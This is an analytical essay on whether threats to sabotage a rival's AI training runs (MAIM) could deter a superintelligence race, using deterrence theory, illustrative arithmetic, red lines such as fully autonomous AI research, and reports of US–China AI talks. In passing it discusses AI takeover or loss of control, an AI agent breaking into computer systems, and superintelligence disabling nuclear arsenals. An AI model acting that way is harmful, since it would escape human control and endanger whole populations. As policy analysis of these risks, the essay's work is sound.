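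When a country threatens to bomb a data center to stop a rival's training run, the target is a large part of what it objects to. Destroying the data center in time would remove the danger, at least for a while, so the country would have a reason to strike even if its reputation did not matter. Other things being equal, this should make the threat more believable than a threat to bomb Shanghai over Quemoy.

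But other things are not quite equal. Snyder wrote that nobody can draw an "absolutely sharp distinction" between denial and punishment, since troops who defend a border also kill the people attacking it. An airstrike on a data center mixes the two even more, because it destroys very expensive property on the rival's soil. NATO's divisions would have fought only if Soviet troops had crossed into West Germany, so Soviet leaders would have decided whether the fighting began. In an airstrike, the country carrying out the threat crosses the border. The strike's purpose is denial, but its risk of major retaliation (p) may be closer to that of punishment.

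### Would a strike end the project or delay it?

The argument that strikes would work depends on the size of the target. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, point out that the most advanced training requires hardware worth billions of dollars, housed in buildings so large and hot that developers cannot easily put them underground. They also say that powerful states could block supplies of the best AI chips for months or years. A country could protect its projects better, but doing so would slow it down in the race it was trying to win. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) adds that large training clusters are slow and expensive to replace, and that even costly fortification may not protect them reliably.

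Few people doubt that a capable military can damage a data center, but it is less clear whether the project would survive. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, note that a country could rebuild, move the training elsewhere, spread it over many places, or put it in fortified sites. They also note that a rival might steal a model's weights, the files of numbers that training produces. The owner could back up those same files, so a finished model could outlast the building where its developers trained it. The project's researchers would also still know what they had learned.

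MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis, reaches a similar conclusion about attacks during training. Developers watch a run closely and can go back to the last good version, so they lose only some of their progress. Abecassis gives the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. It probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached, and Iran kept enriching uranium. He also describes tabletop exercises, in which people play governments. The United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects in these exercises, and both sides slowed down but neither stopped. He admits that the sample is small. Such games can also be weak evidence about real attacks, because the organizers have to guess how well sabotage works.

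Michael Mazarr, a strategist at RAND, is more skeptical. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. That seems a strong objection to any plan to end a country's AI development, but stopping one enormous training run might require far less. The disagreement is partly about how superintelligence will arise. If it comes from a single project that needs a large share of a country's best chips, there are few targets. Mazarr expects it to emerge from a thousand smaller steps, in which case there may be no one project to stop.

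Still, a delay might be enough. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, counts an attack as successful if it sets the leading country back by at least six months. He observes that the gap between the two countries' capabilities matters to a rival, not when either reaches some threshold. In their joint article, he and Wildeford put China about six months behind the United States. On that estimate, a six-month delay could eliminate the American lead, which is most of what China would want from an attack. It would do much less for someone like Yudkowsky, who fears superintelligence no matter who builds it and would benefit from a delay only if people used the time to reach an agreement or make the technology safe.

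A country that can only delay its rival may also have to attack more than once. In the invented figures used to compare the proposals, one airstrike had a 5 percent chance of starting a major war and an expected loss of 55, less than the 100 at stake. Two airstrikes would raise the chance of war to nearly 10 percent and the expected loss to about 107, so the threat is no longer credible if the government expects to need both.

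How well strikes would work depends partly on what governments do before anyone threatens one. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to leave their data centers exposed, so that each can stop the others. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and fortify its AI infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making that infrastructure more resilient instead of trying to restrict the pace of progress. A country that takes this advice is itself practicing denial, because it makes a strike less likely to succeed. A country that thinks it is winning seems unlikely to stay exposed unless it can confirm that its rivals are doing the same.

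### Does halting cost as much as an attack?

A threat that is credible and effective may still fail to deter. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) argues that a country loses essentially as much by giving up its AI program as by having it destroyed in an attack. A threatened country may as well continue, since the attack might never come or might not work.

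Some arithmetic shows how much depends on this claim. Let B be what a country would gain by completing its project, and let s be the chance that a rival attacks and succeeds. Let L be what the country would lose in a successful attack beyond what it would lose by halting. It should halt only if sL > (1 − s)B, or equivalently s > B / (B + L). The table assumes B is 1,000.

| Extra loss from an attack (L) | Chance of a successful attack needed to deter (s) |
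|---|---|
| 0 | No chance below 100% is enough |
| 50 | 95% |
| 250 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 50% |

The formula has the same form as the one behind Kaplan's defense of Dulles. In that case, the attacker stood to lose 99 times what he could gain, so even a 1 percent chance of retaliation was enough to deter him. With an AI project, the prize is enormous and the penalty is mostly the loss of that prize, so the threat has to be close to certain. It must also be believable and effective. If a country thinks there is a 90 percent chance that its rival will attack and a 90 percent chance that the attack will work, then s, the chance that the project is stopped, is only 81 percent.

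Delaney guesses there is about a 60 percent chance that China would attack and cause a delay of at least six months if it expected American superintelligence to leave it powerless. If the United States agreed with him and treated that delay as a complete defeat, L would have to be at least about two-thirds of B for halting to make sense.

A good reply to Rehman and colleagues is that L is not zero. A country that halts keeps its data centers and can use them for ordinary AI, while a country that suffers an airstrike loses them and may find itself at war. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest tying the threat to especially dangerous methods, mainly an intelligence recursion, in which fully autonomous AI systems research and build their successors. A country could give up that method without giving up AI. It might also get something in return, since Delaney expects that a China worried enough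 to attack would probably accept limits on its own projects.

MIRI's essay adds that leaders are often averse to risk. They may halt if they are fairly sure that continuing would lose them a huge investment, even if continuing is better on average. But the essay also says that leaders who think a rival will dominate them if it finishes first may take risks they would normally refuse. Such leaders would expect to lose much more than the program by halting, unless they could verify that the rival had halted too.

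Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a country determined to continue. The country would have to spend money on protecting its project, might choose less dangerous methods, and would reveal its intentions if it refused every demand for inspection. This is a reasonable argument for making the threat, but part of the objection still holds, because making a determined rival spend more and move more slowly is closer to what Snyder called defense than to deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja do not think any state would seek dominance whatever the consequences if it faced such a response, but they offer little evidence for this. Judging by the arithmetic, whether a state would do so seems to depend on how much it thinks it would gain.

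### Acting before the harm

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence because it relies on preemption, not retaliation. They compare it to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program. They argue that the threatening country doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike, and that sabotage can deter even if nobody can prove who did it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* also contrasts MAIM's preemption with nuclear retaliation. But MAIM's proponents have not always kept to this distinction. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, they wrote that the United States must make clear that a rival's destabilizing project "will provoke retaliation". A foreign official who read this might reasonably expect punishment after the fact.

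The Iranian comparison illustrates prevention fairly well, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to respond with. Strategists usually reserve "preemption" for a strike against an attack that seems imminent. A half-finished AI model is seldom that close to harming anyone, so a strike on a training run is usually better called "prevention."

A president who retaliates can point to something that has already happened. When Chinese shells landed on Quemoy, everybody knew who had fired them. Bombing a data center would instead mean acting on a forecast that the project will succeed and that the rival will misuse the result or lose control of it. If the forecast is wrong, the president has started a conflict over a commercial product. Because nobody has died yet, he also lacks the public anger that can make retaliation more believable. Allied objections would probably be stronger too. Similar worries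 held Kennedy back from a surprise air strike on Cuba, even though the Soviet missiles there were much easier to detect from photographs than a dangerous AI model would be.

Wildeford and Delaney point out that most governments regard training an AI model as legitimate and firing missiles at a data center as outrageous, and that MAIM depends on this changing. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to change as officials grasp the danger, and remark that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but a threat made before then would have to overcome the existing norm.

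Prevention also has a deadline. A country with missiles on submarines can wait a week before retaliating and use the time to confirm that it was attacked and by whom. But if a country waits too long to stop an AI project, Mazarr argues, the finished system may be able to block the strike, which would make the threat to stop the project useless. Delaney doubts that even an early superintelligence could disable all of a country's nuclear weapons, so the country might still be able to retaliate. It would then be threatening punishment again, against a much stronger rival.

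The deadline encourages the threatening country to strike early, when its evidence is weakest, and encourages the rival to hide its progress and hurry. Mazarr therefore thinks that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. In his view, nuclear peace depended on both sides being able to retaliate, which left neither with a reason to strike first, whereas MAIM depends on both being ready to strike first.

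Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence, and that frightened states would consider attacking whether or not anyone had proposed MAIM. That is a fair point, but deterrence also requires the threatened country to believe that it will be safe if it complies. When the evidence is poor, a country that has halted its dangerous project might be attacked anyway because its rival suspects a secret one. The more likely such mistakes are, the less a country gains by halting.

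### Threats against the rest of the country

A government that finds its threat to the project too weak may be tempted to threaten greater harm. MIRI argues in its essay that if sabotage only causes delays, the threat will probably have to extend to targets outside the AI industry, or to general hostilities, before it outweighs the prize. In the table, raising L from 250 to 1,000 lowers the chance of a successful attack needed for deterrence from 80 to 50 percent.

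But a larger threat is harder to believe. Suppose a rival sees an 85 percent chance that a country will carry out a limited strike and stop the rival's project. With L at 250, the rival should halt. If the country threatens a general war instead, L might rise to 1,000, but the rival may see only a 30 percent chance that anyone would start such a war over a training run, in which case it should continue. This is Kaufmann's objection to massive retaliation, and if the rival has nuclear weapons, it applies to a large conventional war as well as a nuclear one.

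Punishment would also leave the project running. If a government bombed ports or power plants unconnected with AI, the rival would have a stronger reason to finish its model. Such a threat might be more useful for obtaining inspections than for stopping a project. MIRI's essay points out that using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections is circular, because without inspections a government may not know whether there is anything to sabotage. Threatening other targets would avoid this problem, but it would be compellence, and states have good reason to resist that kind of blackmail.

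A nuclear attack could in principle be a form of denial. Delaney notes that a nuclear explosion high above a country might set its AI development back by years, but it would also wreck much of its electric grid. Calling such an attack denial would not make the threat much easier to believe. A president would gain more from the attack than from bombing Shanghai over Quemoy, but he would still have to expect nuclear retaliation.

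The country that owns the data center can also make large threats. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States could refuse to accept MAIM, fortify its projects, and commit in advance to "massive retaliation" for any attack on them. This threat would have the same weakness as Dulles's doctrine, because a damaged data center is a limited challenge and a nuclear war over it would be far worse for the United States than rebuilding. China might still hesitate to attack. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review said that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and Hendrycks and Khoja observe that no rival seems eager to test how damaging an attack would have to be.

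## Whether AI development gives a clear occasion to strike

A government willing to attack a rival's AI project still has to decide when. Dulles's threat was weakest against an enemy who took territory a little at a time, as China did with the small islands off its coast, because no single step seemed worth a war. If AI progress also consists of small steps, a threat to strike a training run could fail in the same way, even if the threatening government is sure the final result would be intolerable.

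### Salami tactics

Schelling joked in *Arms and Influence* that a child must have invented salami tactics. A parent tells him to stay out of the water, so he sits on the bank with only his feet in it. Then he stands up and wades, and before long the parent is begging him not to swim too far. Schelling also described a truce whose violations grow so gradually that no single one seems large enough to end it.

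Salami tactics work best when the forbidden act is a matter of degree. Schelling thought armies could more easily observe a ban on all poison gas than a limit on its use, because a limit leaves them to argue about how much gas, where, and against whom.

Much of AI development is a matter of degree. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that investment in AI training had doubled every year for nearly a decade. If the largest training run also doubled in size each year, each one would be only twice as large as a run that rivals had already tolerated, but after ten years the largest would be about a thousand times the size of the first.

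Chinese commanders took Yijiangshan partly to test the American commitment. An AI company, by contrast, usually advances in small steps because research works that way, so a rival can't infer much about its intentions from any one step. The company itself may not know which step matters. Abecassis points out in an essay for MIRI that a model built to be better at programming will probably also be better at AI research. Developers have trouble predicting how good a new model will be at a particular task, and they can improve it after training by giving it better tools. A model that seemed safe when its training ended might therefore become dangerous months later, without another large training run.

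### Intelligence recursion as a red line

A red line is an act that a government threatens to punish by force or other means. According to Abecassis, a red line is good only if the rival cannot get what it wants without crossing it, the threatening government can see it being crossed, and both sides know where it is.

Hendrycks and his co-authors propose drawing the line at an intelligence recursion, or fully autonomous AI research, which they distinguish from current research, in which AI assists people. They imagine a developer running 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would take a year.

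Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a threshold like "AGI" would be too vague to shape a rival's expectations. "Fully autonomous" research is a better threshold than most. It sounds more like Schelling's ban on all gas, because research either needs people or it doesn't.

But a company could come very close to full autonomy without reaching it. If people still approved one experiment in a hundred, the research might go almost as fast as if they approved none. A rival would then have to decide whether 99 percent autonomy was close enough to justify an attack, which is the sort of argument a simple line is supposed to prevent.

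### How much AI research is already automated

In September 2026, Anthropic published estimates of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models "lead" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings, so they may not be very reliable. In a system card (the safety report that accompanies a new model) from the same month, the company found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress that it could attribute to AI.

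OpenAI announced on September 6 that it had built an "automated research intern", its term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set priorities.

None of this amounts to an intelligence recursion. But suppose a rival government had wanted to stop Anthropic before it reached one. If Claude's share of the work had started at 1 percent in February and grown by the same percentage each month, it would have been about 3 percent in April, 9 percent in June and 15 percent in July. It is hard to imagine a government bombing a data center because that share had reached 3 percent. By August the share was more alarming, but people were still supervising the work and the pace of progress had not doubled. A government might have wanted to act if it was tracking Claude's share of the work, but the pace of progress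 would have given it no reason to.

Foreign governments also know these figures only because Anthropic published them. A company that thought a high figure might provoke an attack could stop publishing it or adopt a stricter definition of "leads".

Nobody attacked Anthropic or OpenAI over these milestones, but this is weak evidence about whether a threat would be credible, because no government had publicly said what level of automation would trigger an attack.

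### Why a government might keep waiting

A government can compare the expected loss from a strike with everything it would lose if the project succeeded, rather than judging each step on its own. In the earlier invented example, an airstrike had an expected loss of 55 and the rival's success would mean a loss of 100, so a strike that was sure to work would be worthwhile even if the latest step was tiny.

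But the government can usually wait another month. Suppose that each month there is a 2 percent chance that the danger will go away without a strike, perhaps because the project stalls or the two countries reach an agreement. Suppose there is also a 1 percent chance that the project will get past the point where a strike could stop it. Waiting a month then reduces the government's expected loss by 2 percent of 55, or 1.1, and increases it by 1 percent of the extra 45 it would lose by being too late, or 0.45. The reduction is larger, so the government should wait.

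If nothing has changed a month later, it should wait again. Each decision to wait is reasonable, but after two years there is about a 17 percent chance that it will have waited too long.

With these numbers, striking now makes sense only if the monthly chance of being too late is above about 2.4 percent. No intelligence agency could reliably tell a 1 percent risk from a 3 percent risk. A calm government might therefore wait too long, and a nervous one might start a war over a project that would have stalled. The rival may also see the government keep waiting and conclude that it will never act.

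### A border crossing and a data center

If Soviet divisions had crossed into West Germany, thousands of people would have seen them within hours. Both sides knew where the border was, and crossing it was itself the offense. A training run, by contrast, happens inside a company's building. Satellites can find a large data center, but they cannot easily show what its chips are doing. A recursion might be especially hard to recognize, because a developer could run thousands of AI systems doing AI research on the same chips that serve its customers.

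The chips may be outside the rival's country. Chinese organizations have rented computing power in data centers abroad, and the US Commerce Department moved to restrict this practice in November 2026, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

An essay from the Modern War Institute compares this problem with the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. Paper filters on American and British weather aircraft picked up radioactive particles from the explosion. Even then, some senior American officials did not believe, or did not want to believe, that the American monopoly was over until they saw more evidence. The essay argues that the first superintelligence is unlikely to leave such a clear trace, and that people may take some time to agree that it exists.

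The comparison is even less encouraging for a government that wants to prevent superintelligence. Washington learned from the filters that the Soviet Union had already tested a bomb. To stop the bomb by force, Washington would have needed good evidence before the test, when it could have seen only laboratories, reactors and mines.

But borders do not always provide a clear occasion to strike. Many of the challenges that worried Kaufmann were ambiguous, such as communist support for a local insurgency. Even a clear occasion may not lead to a military response. In Hungary in 1956, the Soviet army's actions were unmistakable, and the United States still did not fight.

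### Fast or gradual progress

Abecassis argues that a recursion is the last point at which a rival could react. He thinks it might go too fast for anyone to identify and respond to, and that acceptable uses, such as autonomous programming, would be only a short step from a weapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which they think would give rivals plenty of time. Whether that is enough time depends on how quickly rivals notice. A government that needed six months to detect a recursion and three more to confirm it and agree on a response would have three months left if the recursion took twelve months, and none if it took six. Nobody has observed a recursion, so the projections are weak evidence either way.

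Mazarr expects many small steps instead of one decisive moment. He also expects progress to be uneven, with superintelligence arriving in some fields long before others. He thinks cause and effect in areas such as biology and strategic decision-making are too complicated for even a very intelligent AI to bring gains in proportion to its intelligence. Countries would also need years to turn many discoveries into products or weapons. The Modern War Institute essay notes that technologies like electricity spread slowly, and that a country's ability to adopt a technology widely can matter more than inventing it first.

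If Mazarr is right, a rival has no obvious occasion to strike and much less reason to, because it can respond to each advance by improving its own AI or its defenses. He observes that most reports on Chinese official thinking describe experts who do not expect a moment of profound disadvantage. He admits that this could change if a single great threshold emerged, or if leaders came to believe in one.

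In the hardest case, which lies between these views, progress might be gradual for years and then become very fast once AI systems can do the last few research tasks that still need people. The step from 95 to 100 percent automation could then matter more than all the earlier steps, which would make those steps a poor guide to the danger. The rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's research is compatible with this possibility, but also with Mazarr's view, since the remaining tasks may be much harder to automate.

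### Earlier lines

One answer is to draw the line earlier. Abecassis suggests monitoring the manufacture of advanced chips, or their concentration in data centers, instead of waiting for automated researchers. The possible lines involve different compromises:

| Possible trigger | What a rival could observe | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Making advanced chips or gathering them in one place | Factories, shipments and large buildings | Also restricts harmless AI |
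| A training run above an agreed size | Power use and, with access, computing records | Size is an imperfect measure of danger |
| AI leads a given share of research | Mostly what the company reports | The company controls the definition |
| Full intelligence recursion | Perhaps little without spies or inspectors | May leave too little time |

The earlier lines are easier to see, but attacking over them would be harder to justify. A president could describe a recursion as an immediate danger, but bombing a factory because its chips might someday train a dangerous model would rest on many more guesses. Abecassis accepts that his approach would delay some of AI's benefits, which gives every country a reason to resist it.

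Early lines therefore seem better suited to an agreement than to a threat by one country. Schelling thought that an arbitrary boundary could hold if each side knew that the other recognized it. A limit on the size of training runs would be arbitrary, since a run just above it would be hardly more dangerous than one just below, but both governments would know which runs exceeded it.

### What verification could change

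Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, argue that threats of sabotage would produce a stable situation only if countries could see much of each other's AI projects and could still interfere with them. They think both conditions are probably met now, because the most advanced training needs many thousands of chips, but that this could change. They add that security would have to be strong enough to keep dangerous models from terrorists, yet weak enough for foreign governments to watch and sabotage the projects.

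Inspections could reduce this problem by showing a rival what it needs to see without opening the project to everyone. Hendrycks and Khoja also mention ways to verify where chips are, but doubt that governments will accept such measures quickly without the pressure of a threat.

Better information could make an alarm much more reliable, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a rival has begun a recursion. Spies would detect a real one 80 percent of the time, but would raise a false alarm in 10 percent of cases where there was none. If they raised an alarm, the chance that a recursion was under way would be only about 30 percent. If inspections cut the false alarm rate to 1 percent, that chance would rise to about 81 percent.

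The second warning would be much easier for a president to act on and to justify to other governments. The threatened country would also benefit, because it could halt a recursion and expect its rival to notice. But inspectors can only check for a violation that the two governments have defined. They could count chips precisely and still disagree about whether a research program with a few human supervisors was autonomous.

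### The US–China dialogue

China and the United States have begun to talk about AI but have not announced data center inspections or limits on training. They held their first AI dialogue as part of trade talks in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Vice Premier He Lifeng and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue, and the next round was set for November 27, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

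During President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States later in September, the governments agreed to continue the talks and create a communication channel for AI-related incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The name is slightly misleading, because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general.

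The incident channel still needs rules. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other. He thinks one likely trigger for notification is an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Such a channel could keep a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it would not reveal a successful project that had caused no accidents.

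Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement after the talks included this agreement, and TechRadar notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The agreement covers the use of AI in war, so a company could automate all of its research without violating it.

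Another of the dialogue's aims is closer to verification. In a speech reported by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This might help them agree on which capabilities are dangerous. But each country could share its testing methods without letting the other see the results, and a company could run a recursion for months before it had any model to release.

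## Whether existential stakes make the threat believable

Even a government that is certain a rival has begun an intelligence recursion must decide whether stopping the project is worth risking a war. Eisenhower had good reason not to start a nuclear war over Quemoy, because the United States could have lost the island and carried on much as before. Supporters of MAIM think a country might not survive a rival's superintelligence, and that a threat made to prevent this is therefore easier to believe than Dulles's was.

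### The argument from survival

Hendrycks and Khoja make the argument most forcefully. Most military advantages harm the other side but are bearable, they write. A state with sole access to superintelligence could develop new weapons faster than anyone else, perhaps including weapons that would let it disarm a nuclear rival. An American promise not to use such weapons would not reassure Russia, for example. Hendrycks and Khoja expect powerful states to see such a project as "an imminent threat to their continued existence". They consider sabotaging it self-defense against an aggressive bid for dominance.

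Existential stakes could make a large difference to the basic inequality, V > c + pW. In the earlier example of a small challenge, the inequality held only if the chance of major retaliation was below 0.3 percent. If V is instead 1,000, because yielding would be as bad as losing a major war, the limit rises to 99.8 percent.

Governments have risked nuclear war for less than survival. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that states might do so again, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, to keep a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that others could no longer resist. In the paper's view, this would be especially likely if the rival's AI was clearly improving itself very quickly. But even in the Cuban crisis, Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike. The paper also describes it as hard to imagine a state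 going to war with a nuclear-armed rival to stop something that looks harmless, as a training run would to most people.

### Domination and loss of control

A superintelligence could threaten other countries if its builder used it to dominate them or lost control of it. Delaney points out that an AI takeover in the United States would be no better for China than American domination.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the race to AGI with a nuclear standoff. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nuclear first strike costs 10 to carry out and has a 10 percent chance of disarming the enemy, and that a failed strike brings retaliation costing 1,000. In the paper's model, the prize would have to be worth more than

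(10 + 0.9 × 1,000) / 0.1 = 9,100

to justify the attack. A country that waits survives, and the more destructive the war would be, the more reason it has to wait. In the AGI race, the paper argues, waiting is dangerous too, because the follower ends up either dominated or ruined along with the leader.

This helps explain why fear of superintelligence might push a government to act when fear of nuclear war has usually held governments back. But the paper assumes the leader would dominate completely. Also, an attack on the leader's project could start the nuclear war that waiting would have avoided.

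Fear of domination and fear of losing control support different threats. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, note that human extinction may be substantially worse than an adversary's gaining a decisive advantage, so a government that fears losing control of AI may have more at stake. But it may also gain less from an attack. Destroying a rival's only large project would do a lot to prevent domination by that rival, but much less to prevent a loss of control if other companies, perhaps in the attacker's own country, were building the same thing.

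### How the odds reduce the stakes

The basic inequality assumes that yielding would certainly bring the loss and that force would prevent it. Neither assumption is safe for an AI project. Let D be the loss a government fears, q the chance that this particular project causes it, and s the share of the danger that force would remove. The government should act only if

qsD > c + pW

The table uses illustrative numbers, with D and W both 1,000 and c equal to 2.

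| Chance the project causes disaster (q) | Share of the danger force removes (s) | Value of acting (qsD) | Largest acceptable chance of retaliation (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1,000 | 99.8% |
| 10% | 50% | 50 | 4.8% |
| 5% | 20% | 10 | 0.8% |
| 1% | 20% | 2 | None |

If the government thinks there is a 10 percent chance of disaster and that a strike would remove half the danger, it can accept a retaliation risk of up to 4.8 percent. That is more than it could accept over a small island, but slightly less than the 5 percent risk in the earlier example of an airstrike on a cautious rival. If the chance of disaster is 5 percent and a strike would remove only a fifth of the danger, the limit falls to 0.8 percent. Acting is then worth 10, twice as much as saving the island, even though the feared loss is 200 times as large.

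Someone who thinks extinction would be ten times as bad as a nuclear war would set D at 10,000, which raises the limit in that last case from 0.8 to 9.8 percent. Yudkowsky's willingness to risk nuclear war rests on a D of this kind and a very high q. But if D has no upper limit, even a tiny q would justify an attack, so a government could use the argument against almost any project. American officials reasoned similarly in 1958 when they convinced themselves that the whole Western Pacific depended on Quemoy.

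### Whether nuclear weapons would still protect the loser

The size of D depends largely on whether a nuclear arsenal would still protect a country that had lost the race. The political scientist James Fearon argues that it probably would, in an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy its submarines, mobile missiles, bombers and hidden warheads at almost the same time, and could never rehearse the whole operation. The defender could add decoys and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even if the attacker somehow built a perfect missile defense, the defender could smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities.

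Fearon's example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy compared with its enemies' but is fairly safe from invasion because it has nuclear weapons. He expects nuclear weapons to protect a country whose rival has AGI in the same way. He concludes that neither a sudden superweapon nor a shift in the global balance of power is likely enough to justify preemptive attacks.

Delaney has a similar doubt and adds that dozens of warheads might remain even if swarms of small drones jammed most of a country's missile launchers. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that states can't base their security on the hope that fully automated AI research will achieve little. That is a good reason to prepare for the worst, but a worried government could do that by building more submarines, which is much less dangerous than bombing a rival's data centers.

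If Fearon is right, a country can also wait instead of striking an AI project early. Supporters of MAIM say its threats are believable because the country's survival would be at stake, and the same reason makes a threat to use nuclear weapons against an invader believable. An invasion would also be obvious, so the government would not have to guess what a half-trained model might do. The case for striking early therefore depends on the chance that the nuclear arsenal would not work when the country needed it.

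Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give another reason to doubt that the first country to build AGI would dominate the rest. They imagine AI passing through numbered levels of capability. A country at level 30 might overwhelm a rival at level 15, but perhaps not one at level 29. A rival could also stay close by stealing the leader's models. Very fast recursive self-improvement might create a larger gap, but it would make the builder more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would dominate.

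These arguments justify a much larger cut in the estimated risk of domination than in the estimated risk of losing control. Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten the world on their own, and hidden missile submarines would do little to protect against such a system.

### What leaders believe

Governments act on the stakes as they see them. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, argues in the same collection that leaders' beliefs about AI will matter more for stability than how fast the technology advances. So even if Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, a frightened government might still attack. Mueller mentions Japan, which went to war in 1941 out of strategic desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders might feel similarly if they expected a decisive defeat in the race to AGI. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, warns that a state might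 feel compelled to strike first, even on incomplete information, if it thought a rival was about to neutralize its nuclear weapons.

But leaders may not be frightened enough. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* predicts that policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction if they have no concrete evidence of it. Wildeford and Delaney argue that a government would need to be very confident of the danger before responding with force. They think China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. Under the extended inequality, that choice would be reasonable for a government that put q at a few percent.

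Chinese leaders might also see the race differently. According to Delaney, influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first, because it expects to put the technology to better use. Destroying American laboratories would then be counterproductive, because China would want to spy on them.

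Mazarr concludes that the threat in MAIM "just isn't credible", partly because he doubts that intelligence about a rival's progress could be reliable enough to justify starting a war. This seems too strong as a general rule, since governments have started wars on poor intelligence. But a cautious leader would have good reason to hold back, and a rival may expect him to.

### What the rival thinks they believe

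Even a sincere threat can fail if the rival takes it for a bluff. Suppose a strike would remove half the danger and carry a 3 percent chance of major retaliation, with the other numbers as in the table. The strike is worthwhile only if q is above 6.4 percent. A government that puts q at 8 percent should strike, and one that puts it at 5 percent should not. The rival can hardly tell these governments apart, because both have reason to claim they are terrified.

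The rival may also suspect another motive, since a government that wanted to protect its own companies' lead could describe its threat as a defense of humanity. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether AGI could tempt states into war to secure its advantages for themselves or deny them to others. Delaney writes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, so American leaders might discount another.

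Experts' views do not help the rival much, because experts disagree. Even within the RAND collection, forecasts made in 2025 varied widely. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. Sarah Kreps assumed that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, and Mueller did not expect it before the 2030s. They define AGI somewhat differently, which explains part of the gap. But if a government can find a respectable expert to support almost any estimate, its rival cannot work out which estimate it accepts.

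Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that MAIM works only if the main decision-makers already believe in it and think their opponents regard advanced AI as either extremely dangerous or a path to dominance. The threat may fail if one important official does not think this. Nuclear deterrence did not require Soviet leaders to share an American theory about what the weapons could do, because both sides had seen Hiroshima.

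A published standard might make the threat more believable. Brundage distinguishes a preemptive strike from a threat to enforce well-defined safety rules. If governments wrote down what they considered dangerous before anyone did it, the target would have less reason to think its rival had invented the fear for the occasion.

### Delaney's estimates

Delaney assigns numbers to the main steps of the argument. He considers the case where the United States leads and China threatens to attack, but notes that the roles could be reversed.

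| What Delaney estimates | Probability | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence | 70% | Chinese officials may find such speculation hard to accept |
| If so, China will take hostile action that delays American AI by at least six months | 60% | Starting such attacks may be psychologically and institutionally difficult |
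| If both are true, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war | 60% | American leaders may think China is bluffing or refuse to look weak |

For China, losing nearly all its power would mean that the Communist Party had fallen or that the country was no longer a great power. The 70 percent refers to what Chinese leaders will expect American superintelligence to do to them, not to what it would do.

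Multiplying the three numbers gives about 25 percent, Delaney's estimate of the chance that threats or attacks will hold back American AI roughly as MAIM predicts. This does not measure how likely American leaders are to believe a Chinese threat. The first two steps are more useful for that, and together they imply a 42 percent chance that China would become frightened enough to attack and would cause a serious delay.

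A 42 percent chance of attack is far higher than any plausible chance of nuclear war over Quemoy, but it still might not deter the United States. By the earlier arithmetic on halting a project, the United States would stop only if the harm from an attack, not counting the loss of the project itself, were at least about 1.4 times what it would gain by finishing.

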